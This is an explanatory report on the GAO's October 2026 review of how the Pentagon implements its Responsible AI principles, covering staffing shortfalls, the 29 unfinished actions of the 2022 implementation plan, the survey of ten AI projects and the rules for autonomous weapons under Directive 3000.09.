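# The GAO's October 2026 report on responsible AI at the Pentagon

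## What the GAO examined and why

On 14 October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the Department of Defense (DOD) carries out Responsible AI, its guidelines for safe and lawful artificial intelligence. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who leads AI policy across the department, has supported this approach since 2022 but has trouble with staffing and coordination. The office's Responsible AI unit had filled three of ten authorized posts as of February 2026, and its records from April 2026 listed 29 of the 64 actions in DOD's 2022 plan as unfinished. The department's coordinating council for Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO also surveyed officials about ten AI projects between 12 June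 and 14 August 2025. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the guidelines, and three did not know whether the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these dates, which show that the survey closed fourteen months before publication.

GAO judged DOD by the department's own standard. That is separate from the question of whether the military should put AI into weapons at all, where researchers and international organizations have long pressed for strict regulation, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO's stated reason for its review is practical. The strategy that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 puts speed first, and GAO argues that DOD has to develop AI responsibly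 so that the people who fight with it can adopt it quickly and with confidence. DOD's 2022 plan made much the same argument, that trust overcomes hesitation and so speeds adoption. GAO's criticism therefore rests on reasoning the department had already used, which may help explain why DOD agreed with both of GAO's recommendations.

### What GAO is and what it can see

GAO is an independent, non-partisan agency that works for Congress, according to its *About* page. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 created it to investigate how the government uses public money, report its findings and recommend improvements. The Comptroller General heads the agency. GAO publishes recommendations but cannot force an agency to follow them. If the agency does not act, GAO can go back to Congress, as it did here when it suggested that Congress consider directing DOD to carry out earlier GAO recommendations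 on similar AI problems.

GAO's power to get information is much stronger. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, the Comptroller General can require any agency to provide information about its duties, activities, organization and finances. If an agency doesn't provide a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can write to the agency head, who has 20 days to describe the record and explain why the agency is withholding it. If GAO still cannot inspect the record, the Comptroller General can file a report with the President, the White House budget director, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress. Twenty days after that, GAO can sue in the federal district court in Washington, and the court can treat failure to obey its order as contempt.

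GAO's power to sue for records has three exceptions. It cannot sue over records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It cannot sue over records that another statute specifically keeps from it. It also cannot sue if the President or the budget director certifies that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations and the record falls under one of two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (roughly, internal deliberations and law enforcement files). The intelligence exception is the most likely to matter for a review of military AI, since two of the ten organizations that GAO surveyed, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, do intelligence work.

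The Department of Defense's internal rules are more favorable to auditors than the statute requires. The department's *Government Accountability Office (GAO) and Comptroller General Requests for Access to Records* (2009) directs staff to cooperate and to open all records that are not exempt. It warns against categorically refusing requests for foreign intelligence, even where GAO could not force disclosure, and allows staff to share such material with GAO representatives who have a legitimate need to know. The rules are stricter for military operation plans. Requests for these plans generally go through the Joint Staff to the department's policy chief, whose office has 21 days to decide. GAO can appeal a refusal and expect an answer within 14 days.

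In practice, the Pentagon seems to have cooperated with GAO. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* reports that GAO has long had access to DOD's most sensitive classified programs and has written many reports on them, some of them unclassified, while the CIA and other intelligence agencies outside DOD resisted. A CIA official acknowledged in a 1994 memorandum that the defense intelligence agencies generally sought to cooperate. But GAO must keep whatever it obtains as confidential as the agency itself would have to, so a public report may leave out much of what GAO has seen.

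Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an online news report published the day after the review, attributes the staffing figure and the account of the council's lapse to CDAO officials, and the tally of unfinished actions to CDAO's own documentation. These main findings are admissions by the office under review, so there is little reason to doubt them. The survey answers are weaker evidence. Seven officials said that their systems will have continuous monitoring after deployment, but this is an intention, and someone would have to check later whether the monitoring happened.

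### The mandate and the audit

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review, among other things, how DOD was implementing and overseeing its guidance on responsible AI. The request is on pages 76 and 77 of Senate Report 118-188, which explains S. 4638, the committee's version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. Congress passes this act each year to set defense policy and authorize most defense spending. The committee sent the bill and report to the full Senate in July 2024.

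A committee report is not a statute, and S. 4638 never became law. *FY2025 NDAA* (2025), a Congressional Research Service chronology, reports that leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees instead negotiated a common text and attached it to an unrelated bill, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024. GAO had started work three months earlier. It did not have to wait for the signature, because the law governing its evaluations requires it to act when a committee with jurisdiction over a program asks or when either house of Congress orders a review. The Comptroller General can also start a review without a request. GAO's published protocols for dealing with agencies mention committee reports as a routine source of its work.

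The committees received a "Q&A report", in which each section answers a question printed beside it, such as "How does DOD define and use AI?" or "Who in DOD implements Responsible AI?" The report opens with a short statement of why the subject matters, followed by the key takeaways, and an appendix gives details of the projects that GAO examined. At 24 pages, it is longer than the quick-read products of about two pages described on GAO's *Reports* page, but still compact for a department of DOD's size. The format suits a congressional staff member who needs an answer before a hearing, though it leaves less room for the history behind each answer.

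Bot Mutiny reports that the audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, and the department changed during that time. A new administration took office in January 2025. That August, DOD moved the CDAO lower in its hierarchy, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The new strategy came out in January 2026. The survey had closed about five months earlier, so its answers cannot show how the strategy affected the ten projects. GAO did update its summaries of the projects through March 2026. The counts of filled posts and unfinished actions also date from after the strategy, and they come closer to describing the department as it is now.

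### A central office and the components

DOD is made up of many organizations. The Secretary of Defense leads the department and, with a deputy, several under secretaries and their staffs, makes up the Office of the Secretary. The other parts of the department, which have their own leadership, are called components. DOD's instruction on access to records lists them as the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (which direct forces in a region or for a particular function), the defense agencies and a number of smaller bodies. Under the instruction, the secretary's own office also counts as a component for administrative purposes. GAO uses the word in the more ordinary sense, for organizations such as the military services and the defense agencies.

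Ten components took part in the survey. Five were the armed services: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps. The others were the two intelligence agencies, two combatant commands (Special Operations Command and Cyber Command) and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. Their work has little in common, which is one reason not to run everything centrally. A procedure that suits analysts who study satellite images at desks may be useless to a special operations team in the field.

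CDAO officials described the arrangement to GAO as "federated". The central office writes Responsible AI policy and guidance and offers services such as training, while the components carry out the guidance. DOD's 2022 plan assigns the components specific actions and leaves them to identify the people, expertise and resources they need. One of the first actions completed was for each component to name or hire a Responsible AI lead to pursue the others.

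The CDAO can tell the Army what responsible development looks like, but the Army has to find the staff to do it. The arrangement can fail if a component lacks clear guidance or has nobody free to apply it. Components also need to report back to the CDAO and talk to each other, so that the CDAO and other components can learn what works. GAO therefore looked at both the CDAO and what individual components were doing with their projects.

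### What counts as AI, and how much of it there is

According to GAO, DOD defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions, making predictions or taking action. The machine may do this purely in software or through software that steers an autonomous physical system. This definition is broad enough to cover both a drone that finds its own way and a program that predicts which truck will need repair. It depends on the kind of task, regardless of the danger involved or the method used, so a system built on hand-written rules could qualify alongside one that learned from data. The word "normally" also leaves some ambiguity, since people tend to stop thinking of a task as needing intelligence once machines do it routinely.

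Because the subject is so broad, GAO examines it by use case, meaning a specific scenario in which someone employs AI. Its example is Maven, which DOD established in 2017 as a flagship AI project. Maven's software detects objects and features in imagery and video, identifies and characterizes them, and extracts the results. Military commands use the output to locate objects and to direct human analysts, in near real time, toward activity that looks abnormal or significant. Analysts therefore no longer have to search all the footage with equal care, but safeguards matter because a person may never look properly at an object that the software misses or mislabels.

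The surveyed projects included automatic target recognition, in which software picks out possible targets from sensor data, and agentic AI, systems that work through several steps toward a goal with little instruction along the way. NPR also lists tools that process surveillance and tools that improve tactical decisions.

A use case is a setting and a purpose, not a piece of software. If two commands use the same model for different jobs, that would seem to make two use cases. A large program such as Maven could reasonably count as one or several, depending on how finely someone divides it. Any total therefore depends partly on judgment about where one case ends and the next begins.

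CDAO officials gave GAO a count of 378 AI use cases across the department as of February 2026. EconoTimes reports that they had compiled it from the data available, were seeking more information, and thought the true number was probably higher. An undercount is plausible because the components run the projects, and the central office can count only those it is told about. Federal agencies generally must submit inventories of their AI use cases, but DOD is exempt, and when GAO studied generative AI at twelve agencies in 2025, it had inventories to review from only eleven. The exemption may be part of why the count is imprecise, although EconoTimes reports no such explanation from the officials.

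The figure of 378 projects is best read as a minimum, and the ten projects in the survey are under 3 percent of even that number. GAO did not choose them in a way that supports generalizing the results to the other projects, and it cautions against doing so.

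## The guidelines and how far they bind

GAO measured the ten projects against six tenets that DOD adopted in May 2021. The tenets are meant to carry out DOD's five broader AI Ethical Principles from February 2020. GAO describes Responsible AI as DOD's approach to putting those principles into practice when it designs, develops, deploys and uses AI. The principles and tenets fit on two pages, and the main difficulty is working out what they require of a particular project.

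### The five principles

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense. The board spent 15 months consulting AI specialists in industry, universities and government, according to ASME's *Pentagon Adopts Ethical Artificial Intelligence Principles*, and gave its recommendations to Secretary Mark Esper in October 2019. In a supporting document, the board argued that AI would reach every part of the department and that a competitive advantage in it was essential to national security. It presented the principles partly as a response to that pressure. Esper adopted the principles in a memo dated 21 February 2020, and the department announced them three days later.

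The first principle, "responsible", requires DOD personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care and keeps them responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. An officer who acts on a wrong output cannot blame the software. "Equitable" requires the department to take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. A military system often has to treat people or objects differently on purpose, so the principle addresses differences nobody wanted, such as a higher error rate in regions that the training data barely covered.

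"Traceable" means that the relevant personnel should understand how the technology works and how it was developed, and that auditors should be able to examine its methods, data sources and documentation. "Reliable" means that a system has explicit, well-defined uses and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. Good results on desert footage would therefore not show that a system works in a city. "Governable" means that a system does what its designers intended, that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

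An inspector could check some of this fairly easily, such as whether a system has an off switch or a written statement of its uses. "Appropriate" care and "deliberate" steps are much harder to check, because the principles set no threshold for either. When DOD announced the principles, Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) cited systems that scan aerial imagery for targets as an example of what they would cover. The 2021 memo extends them to all of DOD's AI, at any scale, for both warfighting and business, so they also apply to office software.

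### The six tenets

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed that memo on 26 May 2021 and addressed it to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the combatant commanders and the directors of the defense agencies. The memo, from the Department of Defense (2021), reaffirms the five principles and adds six "foundational tenets" for implementing them:

- Governance: DOD and each component set up structures and processes for oversight and accountability. They also state their policies clearly and give people incentives to follow them.
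- Warfighter trust: the people who will use AI get education and training. The department tests whether systems meet their specifications and suit their purpose, using real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: the department develops tools, policies and guidance that carry Responsible AI through the whole process of buying, building and maintaining a system, with attention to risk throughout.
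- Requirements validation: officials write Responsible AI into all applicable requirements, the formal statements of what a system has to do. The memo includes requirements that the services share.
- Ecosystem: DOD works with other agencies, universities, companies and allies, and promotes international norms "grounded in shared values".
- Workforce: DOD recruits, trains, equips and keeps enough people who understand Responsible AI.

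The principles mostly describe what a good AI system is like and how people should treat it, while the tenets mostly describe what a well-run department does. Asking whether a single project follows all six tenets is a little awkward, because no project team can build a national ecosystem or fix the department's recruitment.

The memo's deadlines also apply to offices, not to projects or their managers. Hicks gave the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (the CDAO's predecessor) and a new working council 120 days to recommend changes to how the department buys AI, 150 days to finish an implementation plan, and until 1 October 2021 to present a plan for developing skilled staff. The implementation plan, which has 64 lines of effort, came out in June 2022, about eight months late.

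### An illustration: finding vehicles in drone video

Suppose an Army team is building software that finds vehicles in live drone video and labels them as military or civilian. This example is invented. The steps below are one reasonable reading of what the tenets would mean in practice, and the memo does not spell out any of them.

The team would write the requirements first. Under the requirements tenet, it would name the terrain, altitude and weather in which the software has to work. It would set a minimum share of military vehicles the software must find and a maximum share of civilian vehicles it may mislabel, because nearly any contractor could claim to meet a requirement like "detect vehicles accurately." It would also specify what the operator sees when the software's confidence is low. Contractors build to the requirements and testers test against them, so anything the team leaves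 out is likely to stay out or cost more to add later.

Under the lifecycle tenet, the Army would then need a contract that lets it inspect the training data and the developer's records, since otherwise nobody could trace an error to its source. It would also need new tests after each software update, because a change that improves detection of tanks can worsen detection of buses. The team would keep a list of known risks, such as snow, smoke, camouflage and decoys, and record what it had done about each.

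Testing falls mainly under warfighter trust. Testers would use footage the developers had never seen, preferably from places where the Army expects to fly. They would also check the confidence scores against a large batch of labels. About nine in ten labels given 90 percent confidence should be correct. If only six in ten are, operators who rely on the score will trust the software too much, which may be more dangerous than having no score. Operators' training would cover the system's failures as well as its successes.

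After deployment, the team would keep recording the software's confidence scores and the labels that operators correct, and compare a sample of labels with analysts' later findings. A rise in corrections during the first winter could mean the software handles snow badly. Someone then has to decide whether to retrain it, restrict it to other conditions or withdraw it. The governance tenet implies that a named official has the authority to decide and receives the monitoring results. The workforce tenet implies that somebody on the team can design the tests and read the results.

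The ecosystem tenet is the least useful to this team. If classification rules allow, the team could share its failure reports with other services or with an ally that flies the same drone, but a sharing agreement would probably need approval from much higher up.

The memo doesn't set a limit on mislabeled civilian vehicles or a minimum number of tests. The people who write the requirements decide both, so two teams could follow all these steps and still accept very different error rates.

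### Memo, instruction and directive

Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, "not a department instruction". She added that DOD has signaled its organizations should implement them. NPR also reports her view that the tenets were not rules, although people who build AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important.

DOD calls its formal standing rules issuances. The two main kinds, directives and instructions, differ mostly in who sets the policy. According to an older Department of Defense summary, the secretary or deputy secretary establishes policy in directives, while the senior officials who run the secretary's staff do so in instructions. The current rules for issuances are in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which took effect on 20 January 2026. They also provide for manuals, administrative instructions and "directive-type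 memorandums". Despite their name, these memorandums are formal issuances, and they carry expiration dates.

Government lawyers have to review an issuance, and other offices, including the department's inspector general and director of administration, have to comment on the draft. An ordinary memo can skip these steps. The review takes time, but it usually gives the offices that must follow the rule a chance to object. The office in charge of an issuance also has to keep it up to date.

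A memo can be more than advice. The same Department of War rules allow "secretarial policy memorandums" to set policy outside the issuance process, and Hicks's memo looks like one. Its wording is also firm, stating that the department "will implement" Responsible AI in accordance with the tenets. A component head who openly refused would be defying the deputy secretary.

The memo binds projects weakly because of its content at least as much as its legal form. The requirements tenet, for example, covers "applicable" requirements and "appropriate" AI capabilities, but the memo does not specify who decides which ones qualify. A manager who left Responsible AI out of a project's requirements could argue that it was not applicable, even if the same wording appeared in an instruction.

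Officials can put a principle from a memo into a formal issuance. For example, a Department of Defense instruction on AI in public affairs repeats the wording of the first principle, that personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care. A Pentagon press officer who drafts a statement with AI therefore has that duty under the instruction.

### What binds a weapon

The law of war applies regardless of what DOD writes in its memos. Treaties and customary law require armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and prohibit attacks expected to cause harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. These duties are the same when software helps choose the target.

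DOD has additional rules for weapons with autonomous functions in Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, and Hicks approved the latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when it uses force. The directive also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, training for operators, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The component that owns a weapon must monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings call for more testing.

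Lawyers must review these weapons before the department buys or modifies them. The review must address all applicable domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. This is a firmer check than anything in the 2021 memo because it applies to each decision to buy or modify a specific weapon.

The directive also changes the standing of the AI guidelines. Under paragraph 1.2.f, the design, development, deployment and use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be consistent with" the five principles and the 2022 implementation plan. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who presented the new version in January 2023, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was partly meant to bring the AI policies into the directive, even though autonomous weapons and AI are not the same thing. The directive does not mention the tenets by name, but the plan is organized around them. Czyz's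 description of the memo is correct, but for weapons the obligation also comes from the directive.

The directive's requirements depend on who or what selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, when the weapon is made available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Both reviews cover consistency with the AI principles and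 the plan.

Some systems are exempt from the senior reviews, mainly supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover paragraph 1.2.f or the components' separate duty to arrange legal reviews.

Under these definitions, the rules for the invented drone software depend on how it is used. If it runs on an unarmed drone and sends labeled video to analysts, the directive probably does not apply, since it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. If the software runs on an armed drone and points out vehicles, and an operator selects each one to attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The rules on testing, monitoring, legal review and AI ethics then apply, but the senior reviews do not. If the operator instead sends the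 drone to attack whatever military vehicles it recognizes, the weapon is autonomous and needs both approvals. It would still be autonomous if it were told to attack only one model of tank, because under the directive, a type of target is not a specific group.

The unarmed version is the troubling one, because an analyst might pass its labels to an artillery unit within a minute, putting a mislabeled bus in as much danger as it would be from the armed drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would presumably bring much more software under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for the more cautious step of tightening the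 existing definitions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no international definition to use instead.

### A directive awaiting revision

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

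A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks a rapid update could pose to American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the human judgment of commanders and operators. If a revision removed paragraph 1.2.f, the principles would lose their main place in the rules for weapons, even if no one repealed them.

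Congress could make part of the directive harder to change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the Senate's defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. A secretary, who can replace the directive, would then need Congress to repeal those rules.

### Shortfalls and violations

"Violation" is therefore usually the wrong word for a project that falls short of the tenets. If nobody monitors a deployed program that predicts which trucks need repair, for example, its builders have neglected something the memo calls for, but they have not necessarily broken a rule. The memo directs the department to set up a testing framework that includes monitoring, but gives no direct order to each project. It would be fairer to accuse the department as a whole of failing to carry out its own policy.

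A component would breach Directive 3000.09 if it made no provision for monitoring an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or if it fielded an autonomous weapon without the necessary approvals. Breaches of the AI principles would be harder to establish, because someone would have to decide what "appropriate" care meant in the case at hand. The directive requires the CDAO and the under secretary for research to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the plan, which suggests that neither document was testable enough as it stood.

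None of these categories determines whether a project is safe, since a team could satisfy the directive and still field a poor system, or ignore the tenets and field one that works well. A project's failure to follow the tenets also does not show that anyone broke the law of war, because a violation depends on what people do with a weapon and what they know at the time.

NPR describes GAO's ten projects as including both weapons and tools, so the directive may well cover some of them. Survey answers about the tenets don't show which projects it covers, or whether any of them broke the directive's rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, so outsiders have little other evidence.

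## The plan of 64 actions and the 29 left unfinished

In June 2022, Hicks signed DOD's implementation plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components coordinate, wrote the 47-page document. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing 'responsible AI'* quotes Hicks's claim that it makes the policy "tractable for implementation". The Pathway is the nearest thing DOD has to a checklist for Responsible AI, so GAO could check how much of it the department had finished.

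### How the Pathway works

The Pathway follows the six tenets. Each tenet has a goal, which describes the result DOD wants, and a numbered set of actions called lines of effort. The numbers have three levels. For example, 2 is warfighter trust, 2.1 is a system for testing AI, and 2.1.2 is a toolkit for the testers. Only the lowest level counts toward the 64. The text of the plan, from the Department of Defense (2022), gives these totals:

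| Tenet | Lines | Goal, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | Modernize structures so that oversight of AI is continuous |
| Warfighter trust | 10 | Make operators familiar enough with AI that their confidence in it is justified |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | 9 | Consider risks from the start of a project and reduce them, without losing pace |
| Requirements validation | 4 | Match AI to operational needs while dealing with its risks |
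| Ecosystem | 12 | Build a shared understanding of responsible AI at home and abroad |
| Workforce | 13 | Give everyone who works on AI the understanding their duties call for |

Each line has an office of primary responsibility, which leads the work, and often several others that must help. The CDAO is listed first on about 30 of the 64 lines, and the components or their Responsible AI leads on about 15. Most of the rest belong to the under secretaries for research, acquisition, policy and personnel. The Working Council acknowledged in the plan that many lines are complex and need input from across the department, so a lead office can finish its own share and still wait years for the others to finish theirs.

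The plan included estimated timelines, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). But only one action's wording sets a fixed deadline. The component leads had six months from the plan's approval, until December 2022, to report significant barriers, such as missing infrastructure for tracing and auditing AI systems. They also had to report good examples of AI use, failures and ways of reducing risk at least once a year. Most other actions could be unfinished without being overdue, although nearly four years is a long time to leave an action open.

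### Examples from the six tenets

Some of the governance lines are fairly modest. Under line 1.1.6, the component leads find ways for users and developers to report concerns about the ethical principles, and make sure both groups know about these channels. A component could probably finish this with a hotline and a few announcements. Under line 1.4.1, the CDAO explores whether DOD needs a procedure for reviewing warfighting systems against the principles, with help from the services' leads, the policy office and the general counsel. The product is a recommendation to the deputy secretary, and a recommendation against a procedure would also complete the line.

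The testing toolkit under warfighter trust (line 2.1.2) is much more work. The CDAO leads it with the research office and the director of operational testing. The finished toolkit must include guidance for testers, templates for test plans, a library of metrics, and software that can detect when an AI system is degrading or under attack. Line 2.2.3 covers guidance that makes program offices responsible for monitoring their AI systems after fielding and gives operators a way to report changes in a system's behavior. Read literally, this line is complete once the guidance is issued, even if no one does the monitoring.

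The CDAO and two under secretaries have to produce an acquisition toolkit with standard contract language (line 3.1.1). The clauses would let the government test a product independently and get an immediate remedy if DOD cannot use the product in line with the principles. They would also cover performance monitoring and rights to data. Under line 3.2.5, the official in charge of privacy and civil liberties is to publish best practices for AI that uses personal information, so it is easy to check whether that action is finished.

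Requirements validation has only four lines, which seems few given how much requirements determine what contractors build. The Joint Staff drafts a memo on changes to the process for the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior body that approves requirements the services share (line 4.1.1). The CDAO creates a repository of AI requirements for common uses (line 4.2.1). The hypothetical Army team with the vehicle-finding software could use it to look up how others had specified terrain or confidence scores. But the line sets no minimum size, so the repository could be too small to help many teams.

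Under the ecosystem tenet, the CDAO organizes an international workshop on AI ethics, safety and trust in defense (line 5.3.3), and the under secretary for research sends the White House a ranked list of research gaps (line 5.2.1), among other lines. Both are small tasks with a clear end point. CDAO's 2022 announcement of the plan, *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey*, lists the other five tenets but not this one.

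Under the workforce tenet, the military departments' leads have to develop career fields for service members who work mainly on AI, including eligibility for promotion (line 6.1.3). The CDAO also has to explore whether the AI workforce needs annual ethics training, like DOD's annual cyber awareness course (line 6.2.5).

### What DOD has delivered

Action 1.1.2 calls for naming Responsible AI leads in the components and giving them adequate authority, staff and resources. According to GAO, it was among the first actions completed. A component can name a lead quickly, but it needs a budget to give that person a staff. The completed status doesn't show how far the components got in providing that support.

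Published documents suggest that at least two other governance lines are complete. Under line 1.4.2, the policy office was to add guidance on the ethical principles to Directive 3000.09, and the January 2023 version of the directive includes it. Under line 1.3.1, the CDAO was to work Responsible AI into the department's data and AI strategies. According to GAO, the CDAO issued a new strategy in November 2023 and guidance for implementing it in March 2024. The strategy supports Responsible AI mainly through better data management.

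The best-known product is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO released on 14 November 2023. The office's announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), presents it as a key deliverable of the Pathway. The toolkit most closely matches line 3.2.1, on a toolkit for people who develop AI products. *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the Responsible AI Division and the Working Council created the toolkit with experts from universities, industry and government.

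The core of the toolkit is an assessment called SHIELD, named after six steps that a project team completes in order: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect via continuous monitoring. Its main product is a set of "Statements of Concern", short factual statements of the project's risks. The team uses them to plan how to reduce those risks, according to the Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. A companion guide, the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), helps the team identify and evaluate possible sources of risk.

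The invented Army team might start with the concern that its software mistakes buses for military trucks in snow. It would choose a way to measure this, such as the share of buses the software mislabels in winter footage. It would then retrain the software on more winter footage, measure again, and decide whether the concern still stands. It would record all this and keep measuring that share after deployment.

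The toolkit links about 70 open-source tools for technical work to particular activities in the assessment. The Department of Defense's *RAI Tools List* describes them as illustrations, many of which DOD planned to replace with tools it would build or buy. Being listed does not count as approval, so teams still have to go through the normal process before using a tool.

Use of the toolkit is voluntary, so it is weak support for the claim in CDAO's *Responsible AI*, a page on the office's website, that DOD doesn't develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the ethical principles. The page presents the toolkit as the way to put those principles into practice.

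The office later released a second toolkit, this one for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The toolkit turns an earlier memo on guidelines and guardrails for generative AI into assessments and tools for project leaders. It shares its structure and much of its content with the 2023 toolkit, so a team that knows SHIELD should find it familiar. The CDAO's announcement quotes Radha Plumb, who led the office from April 2024 until January 2025.

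None of the 64 actions mentions generative AI, because Hicks signed the Pathway five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The closest is action 3.2.4, under which the CDAO and the military departments fund new tools that add to the original toolkit. The second toolkit may have helped complete that action, or it may have added nothing to the count of completed actions, even though it was probably more useful to DOD by then than some of the actions on the list.

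### The 29 unfinished lines

According to GAO, which cites CDAO records from April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 actions (45 percent) were incomplete three years and ten months after Hicks signed it. Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes both report the figure, but neither explains the delay or names the unfinished actions. Other evidence allows a guess at a few of them.

The safest guess for an unfinished action is line 1.1.1, under which the CDAO is to "fully staff" its Responsible AI office. Most of the office's posts were still empty in February 2026, so the CDAO could hardly have filled them all by April.

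A second likely candidate is line 6.1.1, on identifying and tracking AI expertise across the department. It includes developing standard codes for AI jobs in the personnel systems. In August 2024, DOD gave GAO a plan to code the work roles of its emerging AI workforce by September 2026, five months after the date of the CDAO's records. DOD also said it needed more money to do everything GAO had recommended. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. DOD estimated that it would finish its response to a related recommendation by the end of March 2027.

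Progress on the acquisition lines is harder to judge. In May 2025 DOD told GAO that the CDAO had drafted a "decision aid framework" as an appendix to the 2023 strategy, and that the draft was in internal review. The department was also still planning how to identify best practices for acquiring data and AI. Both suggest that guidance for buyers was running late, though neither is the acquisition toolkit that line 3.1.1 calls for.

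The inventory in line 1.2.4 also looks incomplete. Component leads are supposed to report all of DOD's AI activities to the CDAO, with budget details and the names of outside partners. The CDAO's count of use cases is probably too low, so some components may not have reported everything. However, a use case may not be the same as an "activity", and the CDAO might have marked the line complete once a reporting system was running.

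Bot Mutiny reports a possible reason for the unfinished actions: Joint Staff officials told GAO that they had trouble coordinating Pathway work while the Working Council was not meeting. The Joint Staff leads only one action, the memo on the requirements process, so that memo may be among the 29. The officials could also have been referring to actions on which they help other offices.

### Reading the count

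The number of unfinished lines is a poor guide to how much work remains, because it doesn't show which lines they are. Apart from the staffing line, which belongs to governance, they could all come from the 29 lines on requirements, ecosystem and workforce. DOD would then have completed everything on testing and acquisition. But the unfinished lines could also include all 19 on testing and acquisition, which would be far more worrying for anyone who has to rely on the systems.

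The lines also differ greatly in how much work they require. The international workshop counts as one line, and so does a test environment that developers and testers across DOD can use continuously (line 2.1.3). A competent team could organize the workshop in a few months. The test environment needs computers, secure networks, shared software and ongoing funding.

The label "incomplete" also doesn't show how close a line is to completion. The testing toolkit has four required parts, and the CDAO would presumably list that line as incomplete whether it had finished three of them or never started. A count of lines not yet started, or of lines with no work in the past year, would be more informative.

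At least eight lines have no natural end. They include coordinating regularly with the intelligence community's AI ethics team, continuing research into emerging topics and delivering an annual training program. An official could list these as complete once the routine is in place, or as incomplete for as long as the duty lasts. The unfinished share of the other 56 lines would be 38 percent (21 lines) if the CDAO listed all eight as incomplete, and 52 percent (29 lines) if it listed them all as complete.

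Some lines also depend on others. The components can't put the department's AI curriculum into their training programs (line 6.2.2) until the CDAO has developed it (6.2.1). They are supposed to base their measures of progress (1.1.4) on the CDAO's (1.1.3), and the plan for hiring experts (6.1.5) depends on a study of which skills are missing (6.1.2). One late product can therefore leave two or more lines open, so the 29 unfinished lines may reflect fewer than 29 separate failures. A few delays at the CDAO could also hold up work across the department.

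The status of the 35 completed lines is less certain than that of the 29 unfinished ones. The CDAO keeps the records and also leads nearly half of the lines, so it largely judges its own work and has some incentive to be generous, especially where the wording is vague. A completed line can also become unfinished again, as line 1.4.2 would if a revised Directive 3000.09 dropped the passage on AI ethics.

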